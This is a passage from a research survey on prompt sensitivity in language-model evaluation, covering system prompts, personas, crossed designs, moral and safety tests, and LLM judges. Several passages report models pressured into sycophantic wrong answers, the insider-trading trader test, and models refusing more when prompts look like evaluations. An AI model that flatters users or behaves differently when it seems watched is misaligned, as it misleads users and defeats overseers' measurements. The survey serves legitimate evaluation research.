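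The conflict matters when searching for a better system prompt. Training Qwen3-4B to write system prompts using all 30 AIME 2024 problems barely raised its score on AIME 2025, from 47.0 to 47.2 percent. Training on just two problems that separated good system prompts from bad ones raised it to 54.0 percent, and raised the AIME 2026 score from 54.4 to 62.2 percent. Another promising pair reached only 50.1 percent on AIME 2025. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair added only about 1.4 points on AIME 2025 and 2.0 points on AIME 2026. On IFBench, training on the full set of tasks worked better than training on a selection.

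These results don't show whether system prompts matter more than user prompts. Gao and colleagues use "different user prompts" to mean different questions, and they never reworded a question. Their listing of the input also shows the system prompt followed directly by the question, so it is unclear whether they put the text in the system slot.

#### Expert personas

Developers often use the system prompt to give the model a role, such as "You are an expert in astronomy." Such a role doesn't change the correct answer to a factual question, so any effect on the score is a form of prompt sensitivity.

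In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 personas on six models. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6 percent without a persona, 68.0 percent with the shortest version of an expert persona and 66.3 percent with the longest. They suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

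Personas helped more on open-ended tasks. On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge grades replies out of 10, expert personas raised the average grade by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. The judge may have rewarded more orderly presentation in the tasks that improved, since a persona adds no knowledge.

On one benchmark, a safety-monitor persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. This is a different sort of result, because the persona is in effect an instruction to refuse such requests.

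Hu and colleagues also put the personas in the user prompt. The placement made little difference for a Qwen model and Mixtral. It mattered more for Llama, which they class as more heavily trained to follow system prompts. This fits the idea that the effect of placement comes from training, though a handful of models is too few to establish it.

Experiments on personas need a control, because adding a persona also makes the prompt longer. Hu and colleagues found that in models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, every persona raised the grades for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its supposed field, so expertise was not the cause. *Principled Personas* (2025) includes such a control in its tests of nine open models, comparing experts in the subject of the question with experts in unrelated subjects. It also varies how narrow the expertise is, from history in general to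 Minoan civilization.

### Varying both slots at once

To compare a model's sensitivity to the two slots, an evaluator can write several system prompts and several user templates and run every combination on the same items. This is a crossed design. In the manner of Messing's equation for total evaluation error, the average score with system prompt $j$ and user template $k$ is

$$\bar Y_{jk} = \mu + S_j + U_k + (SU)_{jk} + \bar\epsilon_{jk}$$

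Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $S_j$ is the average effect of the system prompt, $U_k$ is the average effect of the user template, and $\bar\epsilon_{jk}$ is chance. If the variance of $S_j$ is greater than that of $U_k$, the model is more sensitive to the system prompts in the test. The interaction $(SU)_{jk}$ shows whether the effect of one depends on the other, as in this imaginary case:

| | User template 1 | User template 2 |
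|---|---|---|
| **System prompt 1** | 80% | 70% |
| **System prompt 2** | 70% | 80% |

Both system prompts and both user templates average 75 percent, so neither the choice of system prompt nor the choice of user template has any effect on average. But an evaluator who used only system prompt 1 would conclude that user template 1 is 10 points better, while one who used only system prompt 2 would conclude that user template 2 is 10 points better.

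A fair comparison also needs the same number of system and user prompt variants, reworded to the same degree. Comparing ten near-identical system prompts with ten very different user templates would make the model look more sensitive to user prompts, regardless of its actual sensitivity to each.

Even then, the slots usually hold different kinds of text. If the system prompt contains a persona and the user prompt contains answer-format instructions, a larger effect in the user slot may only mean that format matters more than persona. The evaluator can run a second grid with the two texts swapped, then compare the effect of rewording each text in one slot with its effect in the other. With ten variants of each text, 500 items and three runs, each grid takes 150,000 calls, although the evaluator could estimate the scores from a sample of the combinations.

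Studies that cross both slots seem to be rare, and the two examples below fall well short of this design.

#### An astronomy test

In *An astronomical question answering dataset for evaluating large language models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of two system prompts and eight user templates on multiple-choice questions. The system prompts were the default and "You are an expert in astronomy". Four of the templates were in Chinese and four in English. The table gives the average score over the eight templates, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

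| Model | Default system prompt | Expert system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM 7B | 53.3 (6.2) | 33.9 (0.9) |
| InternLM 20B | 70.1 (2.7) | 31.8 (1.4) |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.8 (3.6) | 57.2 (2.3) |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 61.3 (6.6) | 63.0 (4.9) |
| StarWhisper3 | 76.8 (2.3) | 77.1 (2.1) |

Whether the system prompt or the user template affects scores more depends on the model. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the user template accounts for 88 percent of the variance in the 16 scores, the system prompt for 2 percent and their interaction for 9 percent, though all three shares include some chance variation. For InternLM 7B, the system prompt accounts for 84 percent, and the user template and the interaction for about 8 percent each.

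One short sentence in the system prompt lowered InternLM 20B's score by 38 points. A fault in how the model or the scoring software handled the system message seems a more likely cause than a loss of astronomical knowledge on that scale. Most of the InternLM models' scores fell towards the level of guessing under the expert prompt, so their small standard deviations there are not evidence of robustness. With only two system prompts, one such failure determines the whole comparison. The user templates also differed in language, which is a much bigger change than a paraphrase.

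#### A test of pressure from the user

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a larger grid of prompts to study whether users can pressure a model into wrong answers. One system prompt told the model to put accuracy first, and the other told it to make the user feel agreed with. The user prompt had 16 versions, covering every combination of four manipulative sentences, including none. Six models answered questions from MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU, under all 32 pairings of system and user prompt.

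The agreeable system prompt lowered accuracy in all six models. The user sentence that lowered accuracy most overall was an instruction to accept the user's version of reality and leave out any facts that contradicted it. Its effect depended on the system prompt. The table shows how adding that sentence changed the odds of a correct answer in four of the models, calculated from the published coefficients.

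| Model | With the accuracy-first system prompt | With the agreeable system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −58% | −84% |
| Qwen3-14B | −27% | −80% |
| Qwen3-32B | −43% | −77% |
| Qwen3-Max | −42% | +40% |

In the three open models, the agreeable system prompt made the user's sentence more harmful. In Qwen3-Max, the sentence caused a loss under one system prompt and a nearly equal gain under the other, so averaging over the two makes it seem to have almost no effect.

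These prompts all differ in meaning. A model that becomes more agreeable when the developer tells it to is following instructions, so the size of the effects is weak evidence of how sensitive models are to form. An and colleagues also used only one wording for each system prompt and each sentence. Adding several paraphrases of each would show how much of the interaction comes from the prompts' meaning and how much from their wording.

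## Tests of values, safety and judgement that have no answer key

With an answer key, an evaluator can check whether a manipulative sentence has made a model less accurate. Tests of a model's opinions, moral judgements or safety often have none. If a model blames a husband under one wording and his wife under another, neither verdict is a known error, so the evaluator has to work out why the response changed.

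### Noise, context and changed questions

A model's answer to an edited prompt sometimes differs only because its answers vary from run to run. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 8.2 percent of DeepSeek V3's verdicts. But when the model judged the same unedited text three times, its verdicts disagreed on 13.4 percent of the disputes, so chance could explain all the changes that followed the small edits.

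The researchers conclude that small edits generally had little effect beyond noise, but this doesn't hold for GPT-4.1. The edits changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts, while its verdicts differed across three repeated runs on only 3.9 percent of disputes. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one edited run has to differ from the usual verdict, so noise alone would probably change less than 3.9 percent of verdicts in a single run.

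In other cases, the response changes because a relevant detail of the situation has changed. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then changed details such as whether the people in danger were strangers or family. Most of the shifts made models 5 to 15 points more likely to break the rule. The researchers averaged over three question forms, both answer orders and ten repetitions, so noise and formatting are unlikely causes. In a survey of 132 people, the same kinds of change shifted answers by 8 to 12 points. A model that ignored such details would give more stable answers, but those answers would not obviously be better.

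A rewording can also change the question by accident. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report making this mistake in an earlier version of their benchmark, which they have withdrawn. Most of its factuality prompts asked whether a text was correct, but one asked whether it contained errors. The benchmark counted a judge as changing its verdict when it rightly answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which suggested that the fault was in the question.

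### Belief questions and factual questions

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026) compared models' consistency on three factual benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench) and three sets of belief questions (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). Consistency is the share of prompt variants that produce a model's most common answer to an item. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had to choose one labelled option at temperature zero.

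| Prompt change | Consistency on belief questions | Consistency on factual questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.015 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.917 | 0.938 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrase | 0.888 | 0.938 | 0.050 |
| Option labels | 0.771 | 0.827 | 0.057 |
| Format | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.130 |
| Option order | 0.328 | 0.485 | 0.157 |
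| **Average** | **0.787** | **0.849** | **0.062** |

Belief questions were less stable under every kind of change, but changes to option order and format accounted for about two thirds of the average gap. Replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference.

The option-order figures are suspiciously low. Average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy, so a figure of 0.485 means the models got fewer than half of the factual questions right when the options were shuffled. That would be very poor on tests like ARC. The analysis may have compared the letters the models chose instead of the options those letters stood for, which would make a perfectly stable model look unstable. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to their original meanings. For shuffled options, they mention only keeping track of the correct answer, which belief questions don't have.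 Without option order, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, a smaller gap in the same direction.

Even this gap may be due more to differences in confidence than to the lack of a correct answer. Models can answer many MMLU questions with high confidence, and a confident answer is less likely to change when the prompt does. Comparing belief questions with factual questions on which the models were equally unsure would separate the two explanations. The consistency measure also counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "disagree".

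### Moral dilemmas

A preference for a label can look like a moral preference. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model chooses who dies. Llama 2 7B appeared to favour old people over young people and men over women. When the researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of its preferences reversed.

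With the new labels, nearly all of the model's valid answers were "(B)". In about three quarters of the original scenarios that compared ages, choosing the first case favoured the older group, so a model that always chose the second case would seem to favour the young.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tried 16 prompt formats. Llama 3.1 70B, the most stable of the four models in this test, gave the same answer under all 16 on only 12.6 percent of the dilemmas. As a control, they used scenarios in which one option killed people and the other spared them. The model chose correctly under all 16 formats on 64.5 percent of these. Formatting therefore caused some failures even on easy choices, but answers to the dilemmas were much less stable.

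The researchers also looked at dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one way. For each dilemma, they compared the answer to the original prompt with the answers to a reworded version under each set of labels, and counted a flip if the three answers were not all the same. Choosing each answer by coin toss would produce a flip on 75 percent of the dilemmas.

| Difference between the groups | Llama 3.1 70B's average flip rate |
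|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| More or fewer lives | 22% |
| Higher or lower social status | 45% |
| Fit or unfit | 59% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Male or female | 70% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are not capable of complex moral reasoning, but their table can be read more charitably. The model was fairly stable about saving humans and saving more lives, and close to random about gender, where many people would say it should have no preference. A forced choice makes a model with no preference pick someone anyway. One of the rewordings also arguably changed the question, by asking which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving.

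In the Reddit disputes, too, the least clear cases were the least stable. Across all the content changes, verdicts that blamed nobody flipped 54.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for verdicts that blamed only the other person. Retelling a dispute from another point of view altered 24.3 percent of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt altered 22.5 percent, but that test used equal numbers of each type of verdict. More than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed only the other person, so moving the instructions would probably alter a smaller share of them.

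### Whether people are a stable reference point

When a test has no answer key, researchers often compare a model's answers with people's. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested whether rewording the instructions also changes people's answers. Human annotators and five open models rated how offensive texts were and labelled the emotions in them. Each task had a base prompt and nine variants. Ten people answered each combination of text and prompt, and each person saw only one prompt per task.

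The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the distribution of answers under each variant differed from the distribution under the base prompt. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

| | Average divergence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Models | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The higher human average does not show that people were more sensitive. The models gave 100 answers each, but ten human answers give only a rough picture of a distribution. Different people also answered each version, so two groups would differ noticeably even with identical instructions. The standard deviation is more informative. Human divergence was about the same for every variant, as we would expect if most of it came from the small samples, while the models' answers barely changed for some variants and changed a lot for others.

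In statistical tests that pooled all the texts, 8 of the 18 variants did have a significant effect on people's answers, when chance alone would produce about one. For offensiveness, answers changed with reversed label order, two alternative sets of labels, added definitions, and a request to state confidence. For emotions, they changed with synonyms for the labels, typing errors in the labels, and an instruction to be careful. The instruction to be careful hardly affected the models.

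Li and colleagues conclude that people cope better than models with typing errors and changes in label order. This is probably true on average, but each change significantly affected people's answers in one of the two tasks. A human baseline therefore also depends on the instructions given. Models' and people's answers tended to be closer when both had the same prompt, so comparing them under different instructions may exaggerate their disagreement.

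### When the judge's instructions change

Many safety tests use an LLM judge to decide whether a reply is harmful, so the wording of the judge's instructions can change the result as well. The rebuilt version of *JudgeSense* measures this for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge sees an item under two equivalent instructions, and sees each instruction twice. The effect of wording is

$$\Delta = P(\text{same verdict after rewording}) - P(\text{same verdict on a repeat})$$

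For example, Llama 3 8B gave a summary the same coherence rating every time when the prompt was repeated exactly, but only 66.8 percent of the time when the prompt was reworded, a $\Delta$ of −33.2 points.

| Task | Average $\Delta$ (points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | −5.7 |
| Choose the better of two replies | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 |

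Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the average loss fell to 7.4 points. Models from the same developer often share weaknesses, so the researchers also grouped the judges by developer when calculating uncertainty. Only the losses on coherence and factual correctness then clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important. Size did not predict stability among three Qwen3 judges with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

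A judge can seem less sensitive to wording because it has become noisier. When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, it repeated its coherence ratings 99.8 percent of the time with the same wording and 79.2 percent of the time after rewording. Inside a software agent, those figures were 68.4 and 56.0 percent. The loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points even though the ratings had become less reliable. The averages in the table therefore leave out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time.

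Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how changes to a judge's instructions affect a safety score. Six models replied to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same replies under 12 sets of instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it rated harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Rewording the instructions could move that share by 20.1 percentage points, even when the grading method and the kind of role given to the judge stayed the same. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every set of instructions, but several models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

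Most of this variation came from copyright requests, where the judge's harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six-model average varied. The judge may have had no clear rule for whether paraphrasing a protected text counts as harm. A more precise definition might help more than averaging over many vague ones. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which instructions were most accurate.

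In Messing's AILuminate experiment, by contrast, the wording of the judges' instructions had little effect.

### Rewording tests of honesty and flattery

A five-day project in 2026 tested the predictions that rewording prompts in safety tests would affect larger models less, and that deeper changes, such as a different tone or framing, would have more effect than typing errors. It covered 14 models and three tests, which measured honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model wrote 26 variations of each prompt.

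The data supported neither prediction. The effects differed from test to test and from model to model, with no clear trend by depth of rewording or by capability, which the project used in place of size. The main exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. But a few weak Llama models produced most of that trend, and with so many combinations of test and variation, one could easily show a pattern by chance.

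Rewording did seem to have some effect. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. But the three tests used only seven base prompts in total, and many scores were close to the minimum or maximum. The project is therefore weak evidence against either prediction.

### What a safety evaluator can infer

#### From one prompt

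One clearly harmful reply proves that the model can produce such a reply in that situation, and repeating the prompt shows how often it does. A safe reply is much weaker evidence that the model behaves safely there, because another wording might produce a different result. Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* reports that trivial rewording could completely change the results of a well-known test in which a model acting as a trader can save its company through insider trading. Comparing one high-pressure prompt with one low-pressure prompt therefore can't show that pressure caused a difference in behavior, so the evaluator needs several wordings of each.

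Testing more wordings strengthens a safe result only slowly. If 20 randomly chosen wordings all produce safe replies, up to 14 percent of all wordings could still produce a harmful reply, at 95 percent confidence.

#### From an average

An average over many wordings estimates how often the model misbehaves when people use prompts like those in the test. It is the best of the three for comparing two versions of a model, as long as the judge and its instructions stay the same. But an average doesn't show which wordings cause the harm. If 5 percent of responses are harmful, the model could be failing one time in 20 on every wording, or every time on one wording in 20. The second problem is easier for an attacker to exploit, and probably easier for a developer to find and fix.

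Averages can also mislead in tests of belief. If a model always picks the first option, averaging its answers over both orders of an agreement scale will make it look politically moderate, even though its answers reflect no political view.

The average applies only to situations like those in the test. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, six models refused prompts labelled as evaluations 7.5 to 13.0 points more often than prompts that resembled ordinary use. Differences in what the prompts asked for may explain some of that gap. But if models are more cautious when a prompt looks like a test, an average over test-like prompts will make them seem safer than they are.

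#### From the worst response found

The worst response found in a search shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is or whether a worse one exists. The evaluator should report how many prompts and attempts the search took, because a failure on the third attempt is more worrying than one on the ten-thousandth.

The response that a judge scores as worst is the one whose score is most likely to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses, a search over 500 prompts will produce about five false alarms even if the model never misbehaves. A person should therefore read the response and check that the prompt still asks the intended question. Running the same prompt again then shows whether the failure is rare or whether a user could reliably reproduce it.

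## Whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts

Data from the five-day project on honesty and flattery did not support its prediction that rewording would affect larger models less. Researchers have tested the same prediction on questions with known answers, with conflicting results. Many of these researchers compared models that differ in training or accuracy as well as in size.

### Evidence that sensitivity falls with size

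In 2024, Zhuo and colleagues concluded that larger models are more robust. They measured PSS, the rate at which answers flip between two prompts, for eight open models on four benchmarks. Llama 3 70B was the most stable, but two of the smallest models, InternLM2 7B and Llama 3 8B, came next. Three Qwen1.5 models had similar PSS despite ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Size made more difference when the prompt contained worked examples. Without examples, four Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 110 billion parameters were about equally sensitive on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Adding examples made all four less sensitive, especially the larger ones. On the open-ended requests of Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge graded the replies, size made little difference, with a PSS of 0.266 for Llama 3 8B and 0.258 for Llama 3 70B.

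#### How words combine

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found a more consistent decline in sensitivity as model size increased. The researchers tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They measured how much a new template changed the way the words of a question combine to influence the answer, rather than how often answers changed.

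They did this by hiding different combinations of words and recording the log-odds of the correct answer each time. An interaction is the effect of a set of words appearing together, beyond the effects of the smaller sets within it. For a set of words $S$,

$$I_S = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

where $v(R)$ is the log-odds when the model can see only the words in $R$. Take the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner. Suppose the log-odds of the answer "beginner" are 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.3 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both. The interaction between the two words is then 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0, or 1.5.

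The researchers rescaled the interactions and compared each one under two templates:

$$\text{change} = \frac{|I_S - I'_S|}{\left(|I_S| + |I'_S|\right)/2}$$

A model's Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) is the average change over all its strong interactions. The change is 0 if an interaction stays the same and 2, the maximum, if it disappears or reverses direction.

In one example, the model had to choose which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

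Within each model series, IPS fell as size increased. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B, so even the lowest was far from zero. Most of the decrease came from interactions among no more than a third of the words. Interactions involving most of the words stayed unstable at every size. A larger model may therefore process "lay eggs" the same way under both templates but still process the whole question differently.

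Some of the instability in the larger sets may come from how interactions are calculated. Calculating an interaction between two words takes 4 model outputs, but calculating one among ten words takes 1,024, and small random changes in those outputs can add up.

IPS also differs from a count of changed answers. Even when a model gave the same answer under both templates, most of its strong interactions reversed direction or changed in size by more than a factor of two. Models with lower IPS tended to give more consistent answers, but a drop in IPS does not necessarily reduce the number of changed answers equally.

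#### Small and large models after fine-tuning

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion. Sadrieh trained each model on 48 datasets with several methods meant to make it robust, then tested it on 11 new datasets with 5 to 15 human-written templates each.

The main measure was the variance of a model's scores on each item across templates. It covered only items that the model could solve under at least one template, so consistent failures did not count as stability.

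The small models varied several times more than the large ones. With the best training method for each model, the variance was about 0.06 for the small models and below 0.03 for the large ones. The gap was wider under ordinary training, because the best method roughly halved the small models' variance.

However, Sadrieh updated all the parameters of the small models but trained the large ones with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. The large models were also more accurate, though only slightly in the Qwen family. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

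The results also depend on whether we look at single items or whole templates. With model size, the gap between the average scores of the best and worst templates shrank from 0.287 to 0.217 in the Llama family but grew in the Qwen family. In Qwen3 0.6B, different templates were best for different items, so much of the variation cancelled out in the averages. In Qwen3 8B, some templates were better or worse across many items, so less of the variation cancelled out. Sadrieh advises caution about Qwen3 8B because its output layer, unlike that of the larger Llama model, received no training.

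### Evidence against a reliable decline

In 2024, Chatterjee and colleagues compared models of different sizes using POSIX, which measures how much the probability of a reply changes when the prompt does. OLMo 7B was significantly more sensitive than OLMo 1B on MMLU and about equally sensitive on open-ended instructions. Llama 2 13B was not reliably less sensitive than Llama 2 7B.

Sadrieh cites a similar result from Cao and colleagues. In their tests of user requests, the standard deviation of scores across wordings rose from 13.3 points for Llama 2 7B to 15.6 for Llama 2 70B, even though the larger model gave better replies on average.

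These models are all old, but newer ones show mixed results too. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They combined four kinds of option label, four ways of punctuating the label and three separators between options to make 48 formats. They also rotated the options through different positions, so a preference for one position could not explain the results.

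The table shows the accuracy of three pairs of models on V\*Bench, a test that uses high-resolution images.

| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.4% | 72.7% | 81.7% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.5% | 78.9% | 81.5% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.4% | 32.3% | 36.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1% | 41.8% | 47.7% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 59.7% | 57.2% | 61.4% | 4.2 |
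| GPT-5.2 mini | 70.1% | 67.6% | 71.8% | 4.2 |

The larger Qwen model's scores varied much less across prompts than the smaller one's, the larger Gemma model's varied somewhat more, and the two GPT-5.2 models had the same spread. (For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the paper's text gives a variation of 7.1 points, which does not match the model's lowest and highest scores.) Each comparison uses one benchmark, so the 2-point difference between the Gemma models is weak evidence that size made Gemma more sensitive to prompts, but it counts against the idea that size reliably reduces sensitivity.

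The type of task also matters. Larger models were more stable when Cobbina and Zhou moved the worked examples, but not on GSM8K, where more than 90 percent of predictions changed in nearly every model, large or small. A rate that high may include changes in the written working as well as in the final answer.

A large model can still be very sensitive, as the 58-point range of Gemma 4 31B in Parupudi's fragility grid shows.

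### The gap between the top two answers

A model that picks the most probable option changes its answer only if the new prompt helps another option enough to overtake it. Let $z_y$ be the model's raw score for its current answer and $z_j$ its raw score for another option. Suppose a new prompt changes these scores by $\delta_y$ and $\delta_j$. Option $j$ overtakes the current answer if

$$\delta_j - \delta_y > z_y - z_j$$

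The left-hand side is the disturbance from the new prompt, and the right-hand side is the gap between the two options. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) derives this condition for tiny disturbances from rounding numbers differently, but the same logic applies to prompts.

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.50 and the runner-up 0.30, the gap is about 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the gap is about 2.9. A disturbance of 1 in favour of the runner-up would change the answer in the first case but not in the second.

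Several experiments support this explanation:

- *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small changes to questions in French. In all six models tested, correct answers were most likely to become wrong in the quarter of items with the smallest gaps.
- *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used the gap under the original prompt to predict which correct answers a Qwen model would lose after rewriting. If we pick one lost answer and one surviving answer at random, the lost one had the smaller gap about 87 percent of the time.
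- *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to questions about images. The text shifted the models' preferences in a regular way, and the flips occurred mainly on items where the original preference was weak.

Zhuo and colleagues found the same pattern using confidence, the probability of the most likely next token. On CommonsenseQA, InternLM2 20B's confidence averaged 0.88 on its most stable items and 0.53 on its least stable.

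Larger models should change their answers less often if they are more confident and if changing the prompt shifts their scores by the same amount as it does for smaller models. Neither condition is certain. Zhuo and colleagues warn against comparing confidence between models, partly because the models have different vocabularies. Changing the prompt could also shift a larger model's scores more. If that shift and the gap between the scores of its top two answers were both twice as large, the larger model would change its answers just as often as a smaller one.

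This may help explain why the two 2024 papers reached different conclusions. PSS falls when the gaps widen, while POSIX can stay high even when no answer flips. A weak model that gives all four options a probability of about 0.25 under every prompt would have a low POSIX because its probabilities barely change. That could be why OLMo 1B looked less sensitive to prompts than OLMo 7B on MMLU.

#### Where the disturbance comes from

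*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* examined the disturbance inside models with up to 4 billion parameters. A model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers derived an approximate limit on how much the log-probability of an answer can change between two prompts:

$$|\Delta \log P| \le \lVert g \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

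Here $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$ is the distance between the two hidden states, and $\lVert g \rVert$ is how strongly the log-probability responds to changes in the hidden state. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers, whereas we might expect it to shrink in later layers if the model treated equivalent prompts as the same. This growth allows a large change in probability but does not guarantee one, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

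Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for the parts of a model that recognize the task in a prompt. They studied attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, and found that some produce words that describe the task. For example, given a prompt for Japan's capital, one head in Llama 3.1 8B produces words such as "cities".

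On average, 73 percent of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples of it. They were more active when the model answered correctly. When they were weakly active, the model could answer with something else associated with the subject. For example, when asked which company makes the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, it might name the film instead of Dodge. Strengthening the heads' output corrected some of the wrong answers, which is evidence that weak activity was part of the cause.

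A larger model might use these heads to recognize the task more reliably from an unusual prompt, which would make it less sensitive to prompts. Comparing how active the heads are in small and large models from the same family would test this.

### Differences in training and design

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in sensitivity because of how they were trained. Chatterjee and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on FLAN, a collection of tasks with many multiple-choice questions and prompt templates. Its POSIX across templates on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.23. Meta's chat version of the same model scored 0.81.

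Instruction tuning doesn't always help. The table shows POSIX on MMLU for a mixture of typing errors, template changes and paraphrases.

| Model | Base version | Chat or instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.13 | 1.41 |

In the interaction study, by contrast, nearly all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions. The two studies used different measures, and the interaction study's main tests varied only the templates. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that most instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to template changes on MMLU, so the results conflict less than they seem. Either way, comparing a small base model with a large chat model would mix the effects of size and tuning.

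Architecture can matter too. The interaction study found that mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive to prompts than ordinary models, even when both used a similar number of parameters per token. The study suggests that a new template may send the question through different experts. If so, adding experts could give a model many more parameters without making it less sensitive to prompts.

Models from the same family also usually share a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers merge the opening bracket and the letter in "(A)" into one token, so the letter is not a separate token. Rosenthal and colleagues found that in formats where this happened, accuracy was lower by about 43 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 18 points for Qwen2-VL. Gemma 3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate, and Gemma 3 had the smallest variation of the seven models in the main test.

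Increasing model size isn't the only way to overcome this problem. Qwen2.5-VL also received merged tokens, but its accuracy was about 1 point higher in those formats.

### Ceiling effects

Larger models usually get more answers right, which leaves less room for their results to vary. The variance of right-or-wrong results is 0.25 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.0475 at 95 percent. If prompts accounted for the same share of the variance at both accuracies, the more accurate model would still look less sensitive, with about one-fifth as much variance due to prompts.

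The HumanEval results of Zhuo and colleagues show how much this can matter. The last column is the variance within items divided by the total variance, as in Brittlebench.

| Model | Average accuracy | PSS | Share of variance from prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7% | 0.10 | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.8% | 0.07 | 16% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 57.9% | 0.15 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 0.14 | 36% |
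| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 0.15 | 43% |

PSS was 30 percent lower for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 3 8B, but the prompt share was only about 16 percent lower. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for roughly half of the drop in PSS. The shares are approximate because the published PSS values are rounded.

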